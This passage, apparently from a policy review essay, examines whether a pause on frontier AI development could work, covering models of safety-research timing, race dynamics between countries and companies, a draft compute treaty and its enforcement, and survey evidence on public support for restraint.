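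Gan takes his main figures from Lifland and colleagues, who gave them "for the sake of example". At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a good risk cap, the chance is about 40%. The leading country can delay about a year before a rival catches up, so Gan requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late. He caps the combined hazard of three companies at 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% each.

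Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would bring a hazard of 2.82 a month, and catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. That hazard is 57 times the cap, so the company's safety knowledge, *S*, has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. When *a* is 1, *S* can grow by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay. If *a* is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, no policy can keep both promises.

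That calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI, so a real policy needs a higher *a*. Gan proposes a "learn-then-replay" rule. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with 12.5% of it instead of 50% and put the other 87.5% into safety. Every advance arrives exactly one year late. Because advancing to stronger models adds as much hazard as operating them, the company needs to halve the danger again, which raises the required knowledge to 4.74. The rule achieves this if *a* is at least 0.69.

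At that lowest productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed when *a* is 1. Learn-then-replay lowers the chance to 2% when *a* is 1.

The cost is 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The figure looks small mainly because services become much more valuable over that period. Customers would receive no services for the first 30 months, so companies would have to switch off products that more than a billion people use. If the regulator can rule out more pessimistic values of *a*, a milder rule is enough.

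| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Lowest cost under learn-then-replay, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | None works |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | None works |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% of services |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% of services |

In the last case, the company spends 7.5 months learning and then gives customers 38.9% of its computing power. Customers still lose about half the value of services over the first two years, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

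A regulator who is wrong about *a* can't keep a promise about dates and a promise about risk at the same time. In another of Gan's simulations, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the cap needs a delay of 12 months when *a* is 1, 25 months when it is 0.5 and 52 months when it is 0.25. If shares of computing power are fixed instead, the dates stay the same and the risk varies.

The monthly cap also allows a high total risk. A hazard of 0.049 a month, which is within the cap, would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the cap until near the end.

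### How much of this comes from the assumptions?

Gan's results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, as he says himself, and are not independent evidence that a delay would work. He treats the drop in the group's risk estimate from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculates from it how much a month of safety research achieves. He therefore assumes from the start that delay helps. Someone who thinks a year of research would barely reduce the risk is, in effect, choosing a value of *a* for which the two promises cannot both hold.

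The results also depend on whether safety methods developed on early models still work on later ones. If half the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, learn-then-replay requires an *a* above 1. So if MIRI is right that lessons from weaker systems would not carry over, this would damage the plan as much as slow research would.

Even so, the structure of the model is useful without the figures. If the company would otherwise develop AI at the same pace after a pause as before it, an extra month of waiting reduces the total risk when

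*m* × *A* > *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of running the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. By month 15.9, little hazard remains and the current model is already dangerous, so a pause with safety research at its usual share would do more harm than good.

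In Gan's scenario, pausing late rarely works better than pausing early, which contradicts the usual preference for a late pause. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would rather slow AI near the end, when more capable systems could help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the very start, with capability researchers' computing power given to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting later does no better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. A later start helps noticeably only if early knowledge also loses half its value. The best time to start is then after 9.2 months, but this lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. Early research protects every later model, which usually outweighs the advantage of studying a stronger one. A late pause may also come too late, since at full speed the hazard passes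 the cap after about 13 months.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. Under the minimum-share rule, a company would spend longer operating each dangerous model, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rule on older models adds 16.8 points, because it slows the company most near the end, when its models are most dangerous.

In Gan's model, a company that pauses for a year at the start while chips accumulate, then uses its usual share of the much larger stock of computing power, finishes only about five months late. Even if it learns nothing during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, because it spends less time with each of the dangerous later AI models. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. But Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year.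 If haste makes mistakes more likely, as people who worry about a sudden jump believe, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit.

Societies can gain some extra safety without waiting. In his companion paper, Gan tests a rule that keeps capability research at full speed but shifts computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the beginning. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. For the same loss of services, the best rule he tested that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Governments could therefore require more safety research even if they rejected any delay, although the remaining risk in this scenario would still be very high.

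Gan counts the services lost to delay but not the people who would die before a safe superintelligence could help them. At the current death rate, about 0.8% of people would die during the one-year delay under learn-then-replay. That loss is small compared with a fall in risk from 75% to 8%. If the risk at full speed were 5%, and every hazard in the model shrank in proportion, learn-then-replay would cut the risk to about 0.3%, so the delay would still be worthwhile for people alive today. At a full-speed risk of 1%, the reduction in risk would be about equal to the share of people who died waiting. All three comparisons assume that *a* is at least 0.69, and nobody has yet measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

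## Could a pause hold between rival companies and countries?

A pause can fail even when everyone involved would gain from it. Suppose two countries both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Each may still choose to race, because it expects to win if the other pauses and to lose if it pauses while the other races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and opponents of a moratorium often describe the rivalry between the United States and China this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replies that the dilemma disappears if governments fear a catastrophe enough.

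### When is racing the better choice?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and, in the harshest version, 0 if its rival wins safely. Both get −*C* if the winner loses control of its AI, so *C* measures how much worse that catastrophe is than a rival's safe win. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

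Suppose the countries are equally capable, so each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. In one of the paper's cases, racing against a paused rival raises the odds of winning to about 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance. The racer's expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The table gives country A's expected payoffs for three values of *C*. Country B's are the same with the roles reversed.

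| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, A should race whatever B does. Racing gets A 0.57 instead of 0.50 if B pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if B races. B should race for the same reasons, so each gets 0.28 when both could have had 0.50. If *C* is 5, each country does best by copying the other, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. If *C* is 10, A should pause even if B races, because dropping out lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which is worth more than the chance of victory A gives up. The best choices change when *C* reaches about 1.6 and again at about 8.9.

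Between those two values, the outcome depends on trust. If *C* is 2, A should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that B will pause too. If *C* is 5, 20% is enough. Governments that greatly fear a catastrophe could therefore accept an agreement with weaker verification.

A clear lead can make a joint pause harder to achieve. If one country has a 95% chance of winning whenever both make the same choice, it should pause whatever its rival does. But with the leader paused, racing would raise the rival's chance of winning from 5% to 19%, so the rival should race unless *C* is at least 3.9.

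The results also depend on the 15% risk. If racing gave equal rivals the same advantage at a risk of only 5%, a joint pause would be stable only if *C* were at least 6.8. The model's assumptions also tilt the results towards pausing, because they include a pause removing all the danger and one country still getting a safe superintelligence. If safety research achieved little, a joint pause would be worth much less than 0.50.

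Whether a pause could hold depends on how governments themselves see the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and safety summits as signs that fear of losing control is growing. These are evidence of concern, but they do not show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good.

### Why do companies race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team scores 0 if there is a disaster and between 0 and 1 if a rival succeeds, depending on how hostile the teams are. On the scale used above, *C* is always zero, so the model leaves out the possibility that makes a joint pause stable in the newer paper.

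In the model, adding teams, increasing hostility, or revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose skill and risk-taking matter about equally, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Two fully hostile teams, which consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, run a 50% risk of disaster, and five such teams run an 80% risk. Halving the hostility between two teams removes the risk. If two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival gives up more safety to stay ahead.

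Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add a limit on resources, which companies must divide between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Similarly, in the table above, when *C* is 5, both countries race if each expects the other to, although each then has an expected payoff of −0.33. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help, but only in some circumstances.

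Both models treat racing as a single decision, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety improves at a fixed rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when that risk is low, but when it is high, the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

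For example, suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety. Keeping pace with safety is then more profitable only if racing carries at least a 5% risk of disaster each year. Below that, the companies would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely. They count only their own lost profits, so they could accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

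Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once and cannot respond to one another. A pause that depends on catching violations is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is a good reason to favour openness about what companies have built.

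*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition could speed up development. In the scenario used for its timing model, three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend development to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. If nothing else pushed it to race, then at Gan's discount rate it would accept another month's delay whenever the delay cut the total hazard by more than 0.0075. In the scenario, the companies keep racing even when a month's delay would cut the hazard by 0.083, which Gan attributes to the prize for finishing first. However, he chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at this speed, so his model offers an explanation of the 18 months rather than a prediction.

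In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. A voluntary pledge would therefore achieve little unless every company joined, and the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Publishing every company's findings immediately would remove the advantage of racing, but it would also help foreign rivals.

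### How long could the leading country wait?

A government could require all its own companies to pause, but a rival country could use that time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project uses a lead of four to eight months. Both figures are judgments, and the first may be out of date.

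The rival might need longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests, because it can learn from the leader's methods but has less to copy as it gets closer. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which is also the limit on delay in Gan's timing model. Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project and calculated that copying would initially account for about 81% of the rival's progress.

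In this scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27% if both pause. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. A two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7% if the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, but the risk is still 79% if the other country continues its own development.

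A joint pause could also fail because a country cheats. Gan gives each country an invented payoff of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival does not answer, and 1.0 for an open race. If timely detection leads to an open race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors can therefore deter a calculating government without catching every violation. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping timely detection, which is far too high if one secret advance could cause extinction.

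Detection also has to come sooner the longer a pause lasts, because chips keep accumulating. A secret project could catch the leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Faster detection costs more, and in Gan's main example the agreement is no longer worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. A rival six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. A moratorium lasting decades would therefore probably have to limit the supply of chips as well as their use.

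The threat meant to deter cheating may not be credible either. A country that catches its rival cheating is supposed to resume racing, but if a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, that country may do better to stay paused. In Gan's scenario, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until the eleventh month.

These dates follow from assumed payoffs. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his scenario the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating would be less tempting if a temporary lead mattered less.

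### What would a treaty forbid?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and other countries would join. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and computing power by comparison with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
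|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared facilities under monitoring |
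| Research on better general-purpose AI or AI chips | Controlled or forbidden |

The upper limit is about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach it. People could keep using existing AI, and researchers could still develop specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis.

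Inspectors would visit data centres, install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check it. They would also track new chips from the factory. This is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The treaty's council could cap annual chip production. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt their projects.

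*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "compute pause button" that relies more on the chips themselves. Manufacturers would build in limits on how much computing the chips could do and how they could connect to one another, and regulators could revoke a chip's licence to operate. A global registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas would support these measures. Most of the ideas come from earlier MIRI research, so the proposal is not independent evidence that such a treaty would work.

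Both groups admit large obstacles. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that some of the hardware is not ready and that governments may lack the will to act. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and putting secrets at risk. They see no political will for it yet and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness.

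### Could secret work or better algorithms defeat it?

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 H100 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 could be difficult. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so a government could probably break the limit in secret. With the methods of 2025, however, that much computation would produce a model slightly behind the best of that year. A training run a thousand times larger would take the same cluster 32 years. The low limit therefore gives inspectors a safety margin.

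Better algorithms would erode that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in three days what once took them two years. To keep the original protection, inspectors would have to monitor computers with as little as a fifteenth of the power of one H100.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts keep lowering the limits on computing power, but the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But they concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect. That difficulty is a stronger objection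 to a long ban than the risk of hidden data centres.

Advances in AI have also made the research ban harder to enforce since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously able to do much to advance AI. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Inspectors would now have to check what people use existing models for as well as whether anyone is training new ones, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive.

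Some countries might also refuse to join a pause or leave it later. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. Governments can still regard that treaty as a success. Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal, so a pause would need a far better record.

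### Could governments abuse the powers?

A government that controlled data centres and monitored researchers could use those powers against critics or favour particular companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This could happen only if the system were controllable, which they doubt. They also suggest safeguards, including international oversight, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

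Restricting research carries a greater risk of abuse than counting chips or inspecting large data centres, because it means watching individuals and deciding what they may study, publish and teach. Chip counts and inspections mainly affect a few companies. A ban lasting decades could not work without restrictions on research, but a one-year pause might not need them, because a cautious training limit could still be low enough after a threefold improvement in algorithms.

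## Do promised benefits make the public less willing to restrain AI?

In a democracy, a pause lasting years would need voters to keep supporting it while companies promised them cures and wealth. Those promises could weaken support by persuading people that the benefits are worth the danger, which can be a reasonable judgment. People might also come to think that the danger is smaller, which is a mistake if they have learned nothing new about safety. But the promises could strengthen support instead, because people who expect a wonderful future have more to lose if humanity dies out.

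### Why useful technologies seem safer

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept for a benefit. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as flying, driving and hunting with the money people spent on them or earned from them. He concluded that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than those imposed on them. Acceptance also seemed to him to increase with public awareness of the benefits, which advertising can raise.

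On Starr's account, the enormous benefits promised by superintelligence would make people more willing to accept its risk, but being unable to opt out would make them less willing. His formula is too unreliable to predict which effect would be stronger. Otway and Cohen (1975) disputed it in *Revealed Preferences*, and people may live with a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, rather than because they accept it.

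Starr had found that people accept more danger from things that benefit them more. But when psychologists asked people for their opinions, they found that people tend to think beneficial things are less dangerous, as Alhakami and Slovic (1994) reported in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*. The link was robust, and it depended on a person's overall opinion of the activity or technology. For example, someone who likes nuclear power will tend to rate it as both useful and safe.

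Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it, a shortcut they called the "affect heuristic". In the first of two experiments, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. The correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two ratings always moved in exactly opposite directions, and zero that they were unrelated.) People polled about superintelligence are probably closer to the hurried group.

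In the second experiment, which bears more directly on promised benefits, Finucane and colleagues gave 213 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, and rated both risk and benefit before and after reading. Students in the high-benefit group read that nuclear power would bring almost unlimited electricity and national prosperity, with no mention of safety. In the low-risk group, nuclear power's average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits.

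Across 12 group averages, covering four kinds of text and three technologies, changes in the rating that a text targeted had a correlation of −0.75 with changes in the other rating. Individual students were much less consistent. The texts shifted the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the wrong way in 23%.

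The main result has held up in a much larger test. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after registering their plans. They found correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 in the two countries. The table shows how each kind of text changed the rating it did not mention, on the same ten-point scale.

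| Text about the technology | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

Praising a technology's benefits made it seem safer, but playing them down did not make it seem more dangerous. Warnings had a larger effect than praise. If the same holds for AI, a campaign warning of extinction might make people doubt the promised cures more than a campaign promising cures would make them doubt the danger.

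Efendic and colleagues stress that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. People might instead reason that a useful technology in wide use has probably passed safety checks. That would be sensible for natural gas but not for superintelligence, which has no safety record. Both experiments also measured only judgments of risk and benefit, not support for tighter regulation.

### Can a better future make people more cautious?

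Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that a promising future can make extinction seem worse. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), they asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They counted a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if the step from 80% to 100% seemed worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. Only about 23% of people in the control group took that view.

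Another group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future far better than the present, and about 77% of them found extinction uniquely bad. Just prompting people to think about the long-term consequences also raised the share, but by less, so the quality of the future mattered as well as its length.

This is strong evidence that describing a very good future can change how people rank catastrophes. It is weaker evidence about restraining AI, because the participants did not choose a policy. In the experiment, humanity only had to survive to reach the good future and did not have to take a risk to get there, whereas the good future promised from superintelligence requires building something that might kill people.

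Whether a larger benefit from AI should make people more cautious depends on what they would lose by waiting. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but lowers society's well-being by a fixed 10 units. If a safe superintelligence would add 100 units, the extra safety is worth only 5, so the pause does more harm than good. If it would add 1,000 units, the extra safety is worth 50 and the pause is worthwhile. But if the pause instead reduces the benefit by a tenth, for instance because many people die before the cures arrive, it is not worthwhile however large the benefit is.

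Unlike a pause, a permanent ban gives up all the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who becomes convinced that those benefits would be enormous could therefore, without contradiction, turn against a permanent ban and become keener on a pause. Any study that asks only about "restricting AI" would mix these two reactions.

### Do people who see more benefit in AI see less risk?

The inverse link between risk and benefit also appears in opinions about AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next ten years. Respondents judged how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

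Developments that people rated as riskier also tended to be rated as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. Some of this surely reflects real differences between the developments rather than a bias. "AI is misused by criminals" describes something dangerous and useless, while "AI improves our health" describes something good. But people who gave AI higher risk ratings on average also tended to see less benefit in it, and this correlation across people was even stronger, at −0.64.

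Perceived risk and benefit together explained more than 96% of the variation in how positively the German public rated the 71 developments, and benefit was a somewhat stronger predictor than risk. The ratings did not clearly depend on how likely people thought a development was. This suggests that promises can strongly affect whether people welcome AI. However, Brauner and colleagues measured whether people saw a development as positive, and someone can welcome AI that improves health while wanting strict limits on how companies build it. On average, the public rated the developments as risky, about neutral in usefulness and rather negative overall.

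*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) later used the same statements with 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. The experts expected more benefit and less risk than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. They may be better informed, or they may like AI more because they work on it, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

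### How many people want to slow AI down?

The most detailed American evidence on public support for restraining AI comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of a representative sample of 1,099 adults surveyed between May and July 2023. The table shows how support varied with the wording of the question.

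| Statement or proposal | Agreed or supported |
|---|---|
| "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" | 71% |
| "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" | 71% |
| "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" | 37% |
| A six-month pause on some AI development, with arguments in favour | 69% |
| The same pause, described from its critics' point of view | 66% |
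| A global ban on data centres able to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| A ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% |

These majorities are large, but some of the support is weak. The shares supporting and opposing regulation add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people agreed with both statements. Only 49% said AI development was too fast, which means at least 22% backed regulation to slow it without calling it too fast. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, so agree-or-disagree questions exaggerate support.

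Many respondents who endorsed a ban may also have been thinking of something other than superintelligence. The survey did not define the term, and about a quarter of respondents thought superintelligence already existed.

Genewein and colleagues write that support for regulation stays strong even when the question presents it as slowing potential benefits. The AIMS survey comes closest to testing this claim with its two versions of the pause question. Support was three percentage points lower when the question gave the critics' view, a gap no larger than the survey's margin of error. This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but critics have many objections besides lost benefits, such as the fear that rivals will get ahead. A six-month pause would also delay any cures only briefly, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would accept a ten-year pause after hearing that it might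 deprive them of a cancer treatment.

### Would feeling safer reduce support for limits?

People who see AI as dangerous are much more likely to want limits on it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the same AIMS sample and measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, an increase of one standard deviation (a standard unit for how widely answers vary) in perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans.

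These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a promise could reduce support by making AI seem safer. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, the high-benefit texts lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. That equals about 0.41 points on the AIMS survey's seven-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. If the link that Bullock and colleagues found were entirely causal, a drop that size would lower average support for slowing AI from about 4.8 to 4.6 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and support for bans from 4.7 to 4.5.

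Both would still favor restraint. The estimate assumes that texts about gas and nuclear power affect readers as promises about AI would, and it covers only the effect of reading one short passage. Years of advertising, or a real cure discovered by an AI, might have a much larger effect. The estimate also leaves out people who still see the danger but decide that the benefits are worth the risk. Bullock and colleagues did not measure perceived benefit, so their results can't show how many people think this way.

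A promise of abundance may not reassure people much if they do not trust the AI company making it. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down, but only 23% of respondents trusted the makers of large language models to put safety ahead of profit.

The role of trust is less clear outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that asked how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was broad, and it was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Political ideology, trust in technology firms and trust in government made no significant difference. But the statement is mild enough that both Amodei, who opposes a pause, and someone who wants a permanent ban could agree with it.

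### What do polls on superintelligence measure?

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for its Statement on Superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5% favoured the existing approach of fast development with little regulation.

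The 64% combines two groups who would disagree once developers produced good evidence of safety. The poll also didn't specify what people would lose by waiting. Most people would prefer a safe version of almost anything to an unsafe one if the only drawback were a delay. Respondents might answer differently if they had to choose between a 5% risk now and a 1% risk in 20 years, with the cures delayed until then. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want companies to rush ahead, but it doesn't measure how long they would be willing to wait.

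People may also agree with a proposal without caring enough to act on it. In the AIMS survey, 72% agreed that AI safety is "one of the most important issues in the world today", but AI ranks much lower when people have to compare it with other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, in which the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so most were not convinced by the promises either.

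Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, also tested which warnings would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from 18, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

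This method can only rank messages against one another, so the extinction messages might still have persuaded many people. None of the 18 messages set a promised benefit against a warning, and the study did not measure support for a pause. Machines that do most of the work could make society very rich, but the strong result for jobs suggests that many voters will hear a promise of such wealth as a threat to their livelihoods.

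Arguments about extinction can still change minds when people listen to them at length. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

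The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Who is asked can matter more than how the question is worded. A useful comparison would be a matching event with an hour-long talk on the diseases that superintelligence might cure.

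### The missing experiment

Whether promised benefits make the public less willing to restrain AI remains an open question. No published study appears to have randomly varied the promised benefits of superintelligence and then measured support for a pause. The experiments on risk and benefit concern other technologies, the AI surveys mostly report correlations, and Schubert and his colleagues did not ask about policy.

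A good experiment would give a representative sample the same short description of superintelligence and the same expert estimates of its danger. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about no particular benefits, moderate benefits such as faster economic growth, or vast ones such as the end of most disease. The texts would need to be equally long and vivid, because differences in the writing could otherwise affect people's willingness to restrain AI.

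People would then say how likely they think a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and which policies they support. The policies should include faster development, a pause of a stated length, a moratorium until developers can show the system is safe, and a permanent ban. Asking about both risk and policy would help distinguish the possible effects of a promise.

| What the promise does | Judged risk of catastrophe | Support for a pause |
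|---|---|---|
| Makes AI seem safer | Falls | Falls |
| Makes the danger seem worth accepting | Stays the same | Falls |
| Makes extinction seem a greater loss | Stays the same | Rises |

More than one of these effects could occur at once and cancel out in the average. To separate them, researchers could tell half of each group that the benefits will still be available after a pause, and the other half that many people will die before the benefits arrive. If promises increase caution only in the first half, Schubert and his colleagues' result would apply to a short pause but not to a long one. Researchers could also compare older and seriously ill people with the young.

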